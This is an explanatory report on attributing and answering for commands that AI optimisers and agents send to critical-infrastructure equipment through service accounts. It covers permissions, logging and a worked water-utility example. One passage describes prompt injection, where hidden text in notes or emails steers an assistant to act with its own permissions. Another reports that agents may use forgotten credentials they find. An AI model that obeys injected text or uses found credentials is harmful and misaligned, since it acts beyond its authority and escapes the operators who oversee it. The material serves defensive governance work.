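# Accountability when AI advisory systems issue commands through service accounts in critical infrastructure

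## Control systems, service accounts and accountability

Operators of power grids, water networks and other critical infrastructure rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Some also use AI advisory systems, software meant to recommend actions to human operators, such as a cheaper pumping schedule or an earlier repair. An advisory system often logs in to the control system through a service account, which software uses and no single person holds. If the account can only read data, a recommendation takes effect only when a person acts on it. If the account also has write access, meaning permission to change values or send commands, the advisory system can start a pump or close a valve without anyone ordering it.

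It is hard to establish how many operators have gone this far. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports on the finance, water and energy sectors. They found no explicit case of generative AI in operational technology and only limited use of older kinds of machine learning. By the end of 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies reported that equipment vendors were increasingly building AI into their devices, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

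In an invented example, a water utility with 30 pump stations buys an optimiser, a program that looks for the pump speeds that will maintain pressure at the lowest electricity cost. Every five minutes the optimiser proposes one speed for each station, or 360 proposals an hour and 8,640 a day. It connects to the utility's control system through a service account called svc-opt.

### From the pump to the control room

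Engineers commonly sort control systems by the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical equipment up to the company's office network. The equipment listed here at each level follows CISA's version of the model, and the right-hand column applies it to the invented utility.

| Level | Typical equipment | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure gauges, flow meters, pump motors |
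| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The controller in each station's cabinet |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems, operator screens | The control-room server and its screens |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (archives of past readings) and other support systems | The archive of pressures and flows; the optimiser |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Billing, planning, email |

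Supervisory control is the layer from which operators or software watch many sites and send them commands. In water distribution, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such systems in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A control server polls the field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, stores the readings and displays them to operators. Commands travel to the sites by radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite, and many of them are setpoints.

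A setpoint is a target value, such as a pump speed, that a local controller maintains. Suppose station 14 receives a setpoint of 1,180 revolutions per minute while its pump is turning at 1,150. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the target, gets an error of 30, and raises the power to the motor until the error is close to zero. It repeats this comparison for as long as the setpoint is in force. Such control loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, so a controller may make thousands of small corrections between one proposal from the optimiser and the next. If the setpoint is wrong, the controller will hold the pump at the wrong speed until a new value arrives or until an operator or a local safety limit overrides the old one.

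Control systems already issued commands without a person sending them before machine learning was involved. NIST gives the example of a rail control centre whose SCADA system stops a train before it enters a flooded stretch of track. An engineer wrote that rule in advance, and another engineer can read it afterwards. A machine-learning model, however, derives its outputs from data, and CISA warns that tracing or explaining its decisions can be difficult. No one at the water utility wrote a rule that station 14 should run at 1,180. The decision to connect the model that produced that number is usually easier to trace to a person than the number itself.

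The levels also serve as barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at Level 1. These rules would not stop an optimiser at Level 3 from connecting to the SCADA server, so what it can do there depends largely on the permissions of its login.

### Personal, shared and service accounts

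A personal account belongs to one named user. A shared account is a login that several people or programs use, typically one such as a control-room login with the same password for every shift. A service account is a login for software. These types can overlap. If a maintenance contractor also knows the password for the service account svc-opt, or a second program runs under it, then svc-opt is also a shared account, and a command issued under its name could have come from any of the people or programs using it.

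Security guidance has tended to treat shared accounts as a greater danger than service accounts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces an entry from NIST's general catalogue of security controls for information systems. The entry suggests that organisations may wish to prohibit shared, group, emergency, anonymous, temporary and guest accounts because of their increased risk. It mentions service accounts as an ordinary type but does not suggest prohibiting them, presumably because automation could hardly run without them.

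WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, warns in *Cyber Resilience* (2024) that service accounts frequently have excessive privileges and that organisations overlook them. It also reports that as many as 94% of organisations in 2023 lacked visibility into their service accounts. That figure is poor evidence about water utilities because it covers organisations in general and the notice does not name the survey behind it. WaterISAC recommends designating "specific individuals or teams" as the owner of each account. Assigning a team is weaker than naming one person, since each member can assume that another was watching. An accountable owner in the strict sense is one named person who answers for what a service account does.

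Four further terms describe what a control system does with an account:

- Authentication is the check that a user or program is who or what it claims to be, usually by means of a password, key or certificate.
- Authorisation is the decision about what that user or program may do.
- Logging is the recording of events, such as logins and commands, with the time of each.
- Non-repudiation is evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later.

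In its baseline for operational technology, NIST recommends generating audit records for every system, but non-repudiation only for high-impact systems, those where a failure could have severe or catastrophic effects.

Even when all four are in place, they may identify only the account. A correct password shows that the sender had the credentials for svc-opt. The permission settings show that svc-opt may change pump speeds, and the log shows that it did so at station 14 at 03:05. A digital signature could prove that the command came from the holder of the account's key. None of these may identify the person who decided to give the optimiser this power.

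### Four questions about a command

Accountability for a command to physical equipment depends on the answers to four questions. At the water utility, each question has a plausible answer, but that answer can be wrong.

1. **Which software issued it?** The log entry for svc-opt points to the optimiser, provided that nothing and nobody else uses the login.
2. **Who gave the software that power?** Someone approved write access for the account. It may have been a control engineer, a manager who signed off the project, or a contractor who needed the system working by Friday and has since moved on.
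3. **Who could have stopped it?** The operator on shift could have, if the screen showed the change in time and the operator had some means of rejecting it.
4. **Who must now explain it?** This should be the accountable owner of svc-opt, if the utility ever appointed one.

Attribution means establishing which software caused a command and on whose authority, so it covers questions 1 and 2. A utility can attribute a command and still have nobody who is obliged to explain what happened. An accountability gap exists when an action had effects but no identifiable person or body can be made to explain and answer for it.

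NIST writes that the chief information officer or chief security officer, along with the chief executive or chief operating officer, "accepts complete responsibility and accountability" for the cybersecurity of the OT system. The same officers answer for safety incidents and equipment damage that cyber incidents cause. This responsibility covers less than it may seem to. If an optimiser sets a poor speed without having been attacked, that may not count as a cyber incident. An executive who has never heard of svc-opt can also accept responsibility for it without being able to explain anything it did.

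Some evidence suggests that companies have trouble with question 4 in practice. Crichton and colleagues report on a June 2024 workshop of US officials, researchers and representatives of five infrastructure sectors, including water and energy. Ownership of AI risk inside companies was described there as ambiguous, and one participant called it a "hot potato" that executives toss around. One remark at one workshop is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the organisers took it seriously enough to recommend that companies clearly designate who is responsible for AI risk.

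Accountability differs from legal liability, which concerns who must pay compensation or face a legal penalty. Suppose the speed change at station 14 bursts a water main. The utility may have to compensate householders whose cellars flooded even if no employee can explain why the pump sped up, so there can be liability alongside an accountability gap. The engineer who approved the write access may owe a full explanation without having broken any law. Accountability also differs from blame, which is a judgement that somebody acted wrongly. The engineer might account for the decision by showing that the approval rested on sound tests and that the pipe had a hidden flaw, and would then not deserve blame for it.

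### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 jointly with eight other agencies. Two are American, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Artificial Intelligence Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA). The other six are the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance deals mainly with machine learning, large language models and AI agents, though the agencies note that operators may also apply it to older, rule-based automation.

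According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligation, so a utility does not break any rule merely by ignoring it. Binding duties must come from other sources, as they do for electricity in North America.

The text's most useful idea for accountability is its distinction between passive and active AI. Passive AI produces recommendations, which CISA suggests operators and engineers feed into their existing change management process for reviewing and approving alterations to the plant. Active AI directly influences control. The agencies urge caution with it because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting active control when no person takes part in the decision. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of plant state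 as the points at which a person steps in.

The same optimiser is passive if svc-opt has read-only access and active if it has write access, even when the model, the vendor and the 360 proposals an hour are identical. Describing a product as "advisory" therefore does little to establish which it is. That depends on the account's permission, which can change during installation or long afterwards.

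The guidance is less definite about which commands need a person. The NSA's (2025) announcement refers to a human in the loop for "critical decisions", and the guidance itself stresses "critical OT operations and actions". Neither text specifies whether a routine change of pump speed is critical. One change of 20 revolutions per minute surely is not, but a few hundred in the same direction might be. Both worked examples in the guidance concern predictive maintenance, where software forecasts when a machine will need repair, and the one that deals with monitoring specifies read-only access. For a utility that has given its optimiser write access, the guidance offers general cautions but no example to follow.

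The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. That rules out the optimiser as an answer to question 4 but leaves open which human is responsible. The agencies also call for clear roles among everyone who develops, deploys, operates and maintains an AI system, and for logs that identify the AI separately from ordinary user and machine identifiers. The log entry for 03:05 would then name the optimiser, so an investigator would not have to infer it from svc-opt.

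NIST may publish more detailed advice. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the agency's OT security guide in January 2026 and proposed, among other changes, new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence.

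## How an advisory system gains the power to issue commands

The water utility's optimiser can control a pump only by sending a message to the SCADA server, which relays it by radio to the pump's controller. People can intervene at several points along this path, but organisations that adopt an advisory system usually remove those points one at a time.

### The path of a command

The change at station 14 at 03:05 took seven steps:

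1. Data leave the control system. The SCADA server polls the stations once a minute and copies their pressures, flows and pump speeds into the archive at Level 3. The optimiser reads them there, for which it needs only read access.
2. The model produces 30 numbers, one for each station. At this point 1,180 exists only in the optimiser's memory. The pump is still turning at 1,150, and if the program crashed now, the water supply would not be affected.
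3. The optimiser turns the number into a write request. It logs in to the SCADA server as svc-opt and sends a short message with the name of a point in the control system, here the speed setpoint of station 14, and the value 1,180.
4. The server checks permission. It verifies the credentials and looks up whether svc-opt may write to that point. It may also reject values outside a fixed range, say 600 to 1,450.
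5. The server stores the new setpoint and sends it to the station by radio.
6. The local controller replaces its old target with 1,180. Modbus, an old and widespread protocol for industrial equipment, has no field for a user's name. A controller that uses it receives an address and a number, which look the same whether an operator or the optimiser sent them.
7. The controller raises the power to the motor, the pump speeds up and the pressure downstream rises. At the next poll the new pressure reaches the archive, where it becomes part of the data for the next proposal.

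Only the check in step 4 depends on the account. It tests whether svc-opt may write to this point, but not whether 1,180 is a sensible speed tonight or whether anyone wanted that speed.

Step 7 makes that limitation more serious, because the optimiser reacts to the results of its own commands. Suppose the pressure gauge at station 14 sticks at a low reading. The optimiser raises the pump's speed by 20 revolutions per minute, gets the same low reading five minutes later, and raises the speed by another 20. After an hour it has sent 12 increases and raised the speed from 1,150 to 1,390 revolutions per minute. Every request passed the permission check, and every value was within the permitted range. An operator who had to type in each increase might have gone to look at the gauge by the fourth or fifth.

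### Five stages of adoption

Adoption usually runs through the stages below, though a utility can skip some of them or stop at any point.

| Stage | What happens to a proposal | Which login sends the command | Least access svc-opt needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Engineers compare it with what the operators did | None | Read |
| Retyping | An operator reads 1,180 and types it into the SCADA screen | The operator's | Read |
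| One-click acceptance | An operator presses "accept" | The operator's or svc-opt, depending on the design | Read or write |
| Automatic acceptance within limits | Small changes go straight through and larger ones wait for an operator | svc-opt for the small changes | Write |
| Closed loop | Every proposal goes through, while operators watch and can switch the optimiser off | svc-opt | Write |

Operators do not keep retyping proposals from a product like this one for long. At 360 proposals an hour, an operator would have to enter a number every ten seconds. Even if nine in ten proposals left the speed unchanged, the operator would still make 36 entries an hour and could mistype any of them, such as by entering 1,810 instead of 1,180.

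One-click acceptance can work in two ways. In one design, the click makes the SCADA server send the value under the login of the operator on shift, and svc-opt stays read-only. In the other, the click releases a write request from svc-opt. The optimiser's vendor can build the second design without altering the utility's SCADA screens, which makes it attractive to a project that is running late. But the operator's approval then exists only inside the optimiser. The SCADA server never learns about the click and would accept the same request without one. (Whether operators go on reading what they accept is a separate problem.)

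Automatic acceptance within limits needs an operating envelope, which is the range of values, rates of change and plant states within which software may act without asking an operator. The utility might let the optimiser choose speeds between 900 and 1,300 and change them by at most 25 every five minutes, as long as nobody is working on the pump. With that envelope, the stuck gauge would have come to an operator's attention at the eighth increase, when the proposed speed reached 1,310. Here too, it matters where the limits are set, because if they are settings in the optimiser, svc-opt has the same permissions on the SCADA server as it would in closed loop.

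Google went from advice to direct control in about two years. In 2016, a machine-learning system recommended settings for the cooling plant in its data centres, and operators applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that operators found this too much work and asked whether Google could get similar savings without it. The new system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted which actions would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and sent those actions to the local control system. That system checked them against its own constraints before acting, and operators could leave AI control at any time. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

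This is Google's own account, and its situation was unusually favourable because it owned the model, the cooling plant and the servers that a mistake would have overheated. A water utility typically buys its optimiser from another company, and a mistake may flood other people's cellars. Still, operators in any control room could make the same complaint about manual work.

Once svc-opt has write access, it tends to keep it. Suppose the optimiser performs badly for a week and the shift supervisor switches it back to advisory mode. That changes a setting in the optimiser, but svc-opt still has permission on the SCADA server to write to 30 pumps. This is a standing permission, which stays in force until someone removes it, whether or not a task needs it. A software update that restores the optimiser's default settings could start the commands again without anyone changing the access list.

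Administrators also have little reason to remove the permission. Leaving it in place usually causes no problems, but if something stops working at two in the morning after an administrator removes it, that administrator will be called.

### What grid operators run today

Public accounts of AI in North American grid control rooms in 2025 and 2026 describe software that forecasts, sorts, explains and suggests. None of the accounts discussed here describes software that sends commands to equipment.

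The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts the state of charge of storage and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. Neither job requires permission to change anything on the grid. ERCOT sees potential for AI-driven automation to improve real-time control in the future.

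California's grid operator, the California ISO, has gone further with a tool for reviewing outage requests, which owners of power plants and lines submit to take equipment out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California ISO, presented the tool as a pilot that would look for anomalies in new requests and recommend next steps, while operators kept the final decision. The tool was in production by the summer of 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which supplies the software.

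As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, the ISO receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Every night, several AI agents analyse over 500 of the next day's outages in less than eight minutes. One agent writes reports, another answers questions about procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Some are triggered by events rather than prompts. As Khuhro describes them, the agents produce only reports, answers and alerts, and human reviewers retain final authority.

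A tool like this can still affect the physical grid. If both the tool and the reviewer miss a conflict between two outages, crews may take a line out of service at a bad time. But a reviewer approved that outage, so the ISO knows whom to ask about it.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include utilities, has built an assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes it as a demonstration that anyone may try and lists "basic suggested actions" among its latest additions. Engineers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies have developed an alarm tool that runs on a utility's own premises. Choi (2026) writes in *Control Room of the Future* that the tool's role is to assist operators and reduce repetitive tasks. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*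 uses several agents to run scheduling and reliability studies at an operator's request. The laboratory tested it on standard grid models rather than a live grid.

The news article *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) similarly reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. This may be one reason the tools remain advisory.

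These reports are a poor guide to how common write access is elsewhere. Organisations such as ERCOT and the California ISO coordinate power plants and lines that mostly belong to other companies. The owners of pumps, turbines and treatment works have more opportunity to connect a model directly to equipment and less reason to present the result at a conference. Vendors and laboratories also know that their nervous audience wants to hear that the operator stays in charge.

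Looking only at service accounts would also miss some cases. CISA's list of AI uses at each Purdue level includes small pre-trained models that run inside some modern local controllers, for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a safe state. A model inside the controller at station 14 would already be past the permission check in step 4, so it could change the pump's speed without logging in to the SCADA server. The list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how many controllers run such models.

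### How permissions grow too broad

The optimiser needs to write to 30 points, one speed setpoint at each of 30 stations. Suppose the SCADA server already has a role for a maintenance program that may write to 40 points per station, including valve positions, alarm limits and the commands that start and stop pumps. The contractor copies that role for svc-opt because they know it works. The account can now write to 1,200 points, 1,170 of which the optimiser doesn't need.

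Copying existing access is tempting where nobody has defined roles properly. Prestwich (2025), in *Using Engineering Access Roles and Credential Management to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, describes electric utilities in which "engineer" or "operator" means different things in different departments, and staff grant access case by case to whoever needs it for the work. Some field devices distinguish only basic from administrative access, and others have no roles at all, so a utility may be unable to grant narrow permissions on them. Prestwich works for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes power system equipment, and the paper draws on industry experience but reports no measurements.

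Even an account with access to exactly 30 points may be able to write too wide a range of values to each of them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues similarly that a rule letting an agent reach a payment system doesn't limit which payments it may make. Permission to write to the speed setpoint at station 14 likewise covers a speed of 600 as well as 1,180. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is developing software to check each action of an agent, so they have an interest in finding ordinary permissions inadequate, but the point about values holds regardless.

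Permissions also grow when several programs use one account. If the utility installs a leak detector and lets it log in as svc-opt, the account needs every permission that either program requires. The leak detector closes valves to isolate a suspect pipe, so the optimiser can now close valves too. Neither vendor asked for that combination, and each could truthfully say that its own product requires modest access.

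*Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST specialists, criticises companies for bringing such habits back with AI agents. People give agents their personal passwords, which creates accountability gaps because the records no longer show whether the person or the software acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also objects to long-lived keys and tokens, because a static key works for any person or program that holds a copy, and developers often leave copies unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post draws on public comments and discussions with companies, and it does not count how many organisations do these things. It covers business software in general, not control systems specifically.

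Long-lived passwords may be harder to eliminate in control systems than in offices. According to Prestwich, many utilities still use shared or static passwords for field devices and rarely change them. If a password changes during an outage, a technician may be unable to reach the equipment that needs repair. A SCADA system or other application that uses the old password may also lose its connection. An administrator who is unsure which programs use svc-opt therefore has a sound operational reason to leave its password unchanged, and that reason gets stronger with every program that shares the account.

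Independent measurements of these problems are scarce. The most concrete evidence comes from one US critical infrastructure organisation, which invited CISA and the Coast Guard to search its networks for intruders. CISA (2025) published the results as advisory AA25-212A. The team found no sign of an intruder, but it did find a few local administrator accounts with the same passwords on many workstations. The scripts that created these accounts stored their passwords in plain text, and the passwords never expired. With the organisation's permission, the analysts used a password from one script to log in to a workstation as its administrator, and from there connected to a second workstation.

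They also found that a standard user account on an ordinary office workstation could connect to a machine in the part of the network that held the SCADA systems, although firewalls or access lists should have blocked the connection. The organisation had designated a few computers as controlled entry points for remote access, but they lacked the stricter configuration and monitoring that such machines need.

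The advisory is strong evidence about one operator, because the analysts tested what they found, but it is weaker evidence about accounts like svc-opt. The shared passwords affected workstations and no servers, an open connection to a SCADA network is much less than permission to change a setpoint, and the advisory does not mention AI. It does show that a serious operator can have both identical passwords and a poorly enforced network boundary. In that situation, an excess permission on a service account would be available to more people than the utility intended.

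Surveys cover more organisations, but their findings are less certain. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey by Netwrix, which sells identity security and so profits if readers worry about the accounts AI tools use. Three-quarters of organisations said they were not fully overseeing what those accounts do, and just over 40% said they let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. The three-quarters could include companies that monitor nine accounts out of ten, since that is not full oversight. Like the 94% that WaterISAC reported, these figures are not specific to utilities.

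### The confused deputy

A program with broad permissions can do harm even if its credentials never leak and its code works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could choose the file where it wrote its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

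One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer did not. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it served two parties, used authority granted by one to carry out the other's request, and could not tell which authority it was using.

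The optimiser can end up in the same position. Suppose it has a web page where office planners set the pressure they want in each district. A planner has no SCADA login and cannot change a pump speed directly, but entering a higher pressure causes the optimiser to raise the speeds of six pumps under svc-opt. The SCADA server checks that svc-opt has permission, but no step checks whether the planner was entitled to change the pump speeds.

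Prompt injection means placing text in material that a large language model will read, so that the model treats it as instructions. CISA lists it among the security risks specific to AI. An assistant that reads maintenance notes, supplier emails or alarm descriptions takes in text from many people who have no authority over the plant. If it follows an instruction hidden in that text, it acts with its own permissions. Whoever wrote the instruction needs no password, and the account, credentials and command would all look normal to the server.

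The optimiser in the example works on numbers and reads no text, so prompt injection in this sense does not apply to it. The nearest equivalent is a false reading, because anyone who can alter a pressure value in the archive can influence a pump speed. CISA notes that organisations typically use language models at the business levels, possibly on data exported from the control network. An assistant there cannot operate equipment unless somebody has also given it a route to the control system and an account with write access. The utility decides whether to grant that access, but it can manage the danger only while it keeps track of what it has granted.

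Narrower permissions limit the damage but do not remove the confusion over whose authority is being used. If svc-opt can write only to pump speeds, a planner or a false reading can still cause a wrong speed but cannot open a valve. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the billing file, which the customer did not have.

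### Relays and automatic generation control

An experienced grid engineer might find these concerns exaggerated. Power systems act thousands of times a day without a named person behind each command, just as the rail system does when it stops a train before a flooded track.

Automatic generation control, for instance, adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds so that each region of the grid meets its obligations. Leaving aside a small correction for metering errors, it works from this formula:

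ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

ACE is the area control error, in megawatts. NI_A and NI_S are the region's actual and scheduled net exports, and F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B is the region's frequency bias, a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, for how much the region should help when the frequency moves. Suppose a region with a bias of −50 should export 500 megawatts but exports 480, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz when it should be 60. The first term is −20 and the second subtracts another 10, so the error is −30. The software then signals power plants to raise their output to make up the 30 megawatts.

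A protection relay acts faster still. It measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker if the current looks like a fault. One standard curve sets the delay in seconds at t = TMS × 0.14 ÷ ((I ÷ I_s)^0.02 − 1), where I is the measured current, I_s is the threshold and TMS is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With a threshold of 400 amperes and a multiplier of 0.1, the relay opens the breaker after about half a second at 1,600 amperes. Nobody in the control room could approve that in time or would want the relay to wait for approval.

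Yet utilities can normally answer for what a relay did. An engineer calculated the threshold and the multiplier, and a technician can test the relay by feeding it a range of currents. After an event, anyone with the settings and the measured current can repeat the calculation. If the breaker opened after 0.2 seconds, the relay was defective or somebody had entered the wrong settings, and the utility has someone to ask about either fault.

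Fixed logic can still cause harm. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 report on the previous year's blackout described how a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio although the line had no fault. Heavy current and low voltage had produced a measurement that fell within the relay's settings for a distant fault. The relay operated as set, and the loss of the line helped start a cascade that left millions of people without power. But the investigators could identify which relay had acted, what it had measured and why that measurement opened the breaker.

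The engineer's objection is therefore partly right, because accountability does not require a person to order every command. If it did, the grid could not run. But engineers can test a relay's behaviour thoroughly, and that behaviour stays the same until somebody changes it, which may not be true of the optimiser.

One difference is how thoroughly each device can be tested. A technician can take a simple overcurrent relay through its whole range of currents in an afternoon. The optimiser reads a pressure, a flow and a speed from each of 30 stations, or 90 values in all. If each value could take only ten levels, there would be 10^90 combinations. Engineers can test only a tiny sample of these and have to trust that the model behaves reasonably in between. Choi lists extreme cases on which a model has never trained among the obstacles to using AI in grid operation, and a water utility most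 needs its pumps in such cases.

Whoever approves a service account also approves, perhaps without realising it, every later version of the software that logs in with it. For example, an engineer might watch the optimiser for six weeks and approve write access in March. If the vendor retrains the model on new data three times by September, the account will still have the same role and password, but the program using it will choose different speeds from the same readings.

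The software's results can get worse even if the software doesn't change. CISA warns of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because it receives data unlike the data it learned from. If the utility replaces an old pipe with a wider one, the pressures along it change, and a model that learned from the old pipe may misjudge them. A relay's settings can also go out of date when the network around it changes, but the engineer responsible for the relay can see the old assumption in the calculation, whereas the optimiser's assumptions about the pipe are spread across its parameters. Language models can also produce different outputs from the same input, because their developers usually build in some randomness.

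A utility can close much of this gap. It can refuse automatic updates, keep a copy of each version and treat a new model like any other change to the plant. A numerical model without built-in randomness then gives the same answer to the same readings, so an investigator can rerun it for 03:05 and see whether it produces 1,180. The investigator can also estimate why the model gave that answer, using methods such as SHAP, which ERCOT describes as assigning each input a share of the model's output. SHAP might attribute most of the increase at station 14 to a low pressure reading, which would at least give someone a reason to check the gauge, but it would not identify who had agreed to let the optimiser act on that gauge's readings.

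An optimiser managed in this way resembles automatic generation control. Its inner workings are harder to read, but it has one kind of output, and engineers can set limits on it. An AI agent that chooses among many tools is less predictable. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that engineers can list everything a conventional service may do by reading its code, whereas a model selects an agent's actions while it is running. NIST adds that agents may pursue a goal in unexpected ways, including by using forgotten credentials they find. The permissions of the agent's account may be the utility's only complete list of what the agent can do. In that case, their breadth matters far more than it would for a relay or even the optimiser.

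Models may also come to influence older automation, such as protective relays. EPRI is developing an assistant called Raphson for engineers who plan the grid. Its example agent for protection work runs short-circuit simulations, checks that relays will operate in the right order, and updates and documents their settings. An engineer approves the scope of the work and reviews the results. A relay with those settings would still follow a fixed formula that anyone can recalculate, but the engineer who approved the settings would have to explain a threshold that a model had proposed.

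## What the records show after a command

On a later night a water main bursts near station 14, and an engineer opens the SCADA server's log. One line reads: 02:10, svc-opt, station 14 pump speed, 82%. The server records speeds as a percentage of the pump's maximum of 1,450 revolutions per minute, so the new setpoint was about 1,189. The entry is accurate, but at least four different events could have produced it:

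- The model proposed a higher speed and the optimiser sent the command.
- A support engineer at the vendor, connected remotely to the optimiser's server, typed the value in during a test.
- A script that a contractor left behind after the installation sets the pump to 82% every night.
- Someone found the password for svc-opt in a configuration file and logged in from another computer.

The time of the entry hardly narrows the list. The optimiser runs every five minutes, so a command from the model could well arrive at 02:10, but a nightly script would probably also be scheduled for a round time. Other records could show which of the four causes was responsible, if the utility keeps them.

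| Cause | Where to look | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The optimiser's list of proposals | A matching proposal for station 14 in the 02:10 run |
| The vendor's remote session | The log of the remote-access gateway | A session open at 02:10 |
| A scheduled script | The task history on the optimiser's server | A job that started at 02:10, with the values it used |
| A person with the stored password | The network address behind the SCADA login | A login from a machine other than the optimiser's server |

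The network address is probably the easiest of these to record, and it would reveal a login from an unexpected workstation. It would not show whether the model, the script or the vendor's session sent the command, because all three could send it from the optimiser's server.

Even a serious operator may lack these records. At the organisation that CISA and the Coast Guard searched for intruders, Windows recorded which programs started but not the arguments that users or scripts passed to them. On the optimiser's server, such a log would show that a script ran at 02:10, but might not show which script or what speed it sent. Workstation logs were also missing from the organisation's central log system, so the analysts could not check logins for misuse of the shared administrator passwords. They found no intruder, but poor logs prevented some of their planned searches, so they could have missed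 one.

### Three levels of attribution

An investigator can trace the 02:10 command to an account, to a piece of software or to a person.

At the account level, the utility knows which login sent the command. The log line is enough for that.

At the software level, the records show which program sent the command, which running copy of it, and which version. The copy matters because the utility may run a live optimiser and a test one that both log in as svc-opt. The version matters because the vendor may have retrained the model since the engineers tested it.

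At the authority level, the utility knows who allowed the software to send this kind of command, and on what terms. That person might be the operator who pressed "accept" at 02:09 or the control engineer who approved automatic changes in March. If an outsider used a stored password, nobody authorised the command, and the utility could stop examining the model and investigate a break-in instead.

A utility can do well at one level and fail at the next. For example, it might know the exact version of the optimiser but have no record of who approved its write access. Kurtz and Krawiecka assert in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. This is two practitioners' judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the "hot potato" remark from the 2024 workshop.

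### Why the trail often stops at the account

Even the account name may be gone by the time the command reaches the pump's controller, because Modbus messages carry no user name. Many operators still use old industrial protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks", according to February 2026 CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk. Without authentication, a controller cannot distinguish the SCADA server from a device imitating it, and without an integrity check, it cannot detect that someone altered the value on the way. The server's log would then show what the server sent, which might differ from what station 14 received.

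Secure versions of these protocols have existed for over two decades, but replacing equipment is expensive and operators worry about interruptions. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a cheaper option, which is to keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network. The gateway protects messages only within the part of the network it covers, and confirming which device sent a message does not identify the person or program behind it.

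Some systems record logins but not commands. If the optimiser opened its connection on 3 March and kept it open for six months, the log would contain one login entry and none of the pump speeds it set. The product may not let the operator turn on command logging. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of OT products, lists limited logging as a common weakness of those products.

Mismatched clocks can also make the records misleading. Suppose the SCADA server's clock runs four minutes ahead of the remote-access gateway's. A command that the server logs at 02:10 went out at 02:06 by the gateway's clock. If the gateway shows that the vendor's session ended at 02:07, the session was still open when the command went out, even though the uncorrected logs seem to clear the vendor. A clock error of more than two and a half minutes can also make a command appear to come from the wrong run of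 the optimiser.

Logs may also be gone by the time anyone needs them. CISA's analysts found that the organisation they visited had not kept its logs long enough to examine past activity thoroughly. If a pressure surge weakens a pipe and the pipe bursts six weeks later, a utility that keeps logs for 30 days will no longer have the logs from the surge.

Some operators must keep logs by law, but a utility with an optimiser like this one could easily store far more than the minimum. The optimiser's 90 readings and 30 proposals every five minutes come to 34,560 numbers a day. At 20 bytes each, they take up about 0.7 megabytes a day, or roughly 250 megabytes a year. Logs for an AI agent that reads long documents would need much more space.

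### Contents of an adequate record

To reach the authority level, the utility needs seven pieces of information about each command. For the one at 02:10, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The 90 readings from the 02:09 poll, including a pressure of 3.1 bar at station 14 |
| Model version | Optimiser 4.2, live copy, model retrained on 14 August |
| Recommendation | Raise station 14 from 1,165 to 1,276 revolutions per minute (88%) |
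| Limits in force | 900 to 1,300; at most 25 per five minutes; nobody working on the pump |
| Authority | Automatic changes within these limits, approved by a named control engineer on 9 March |
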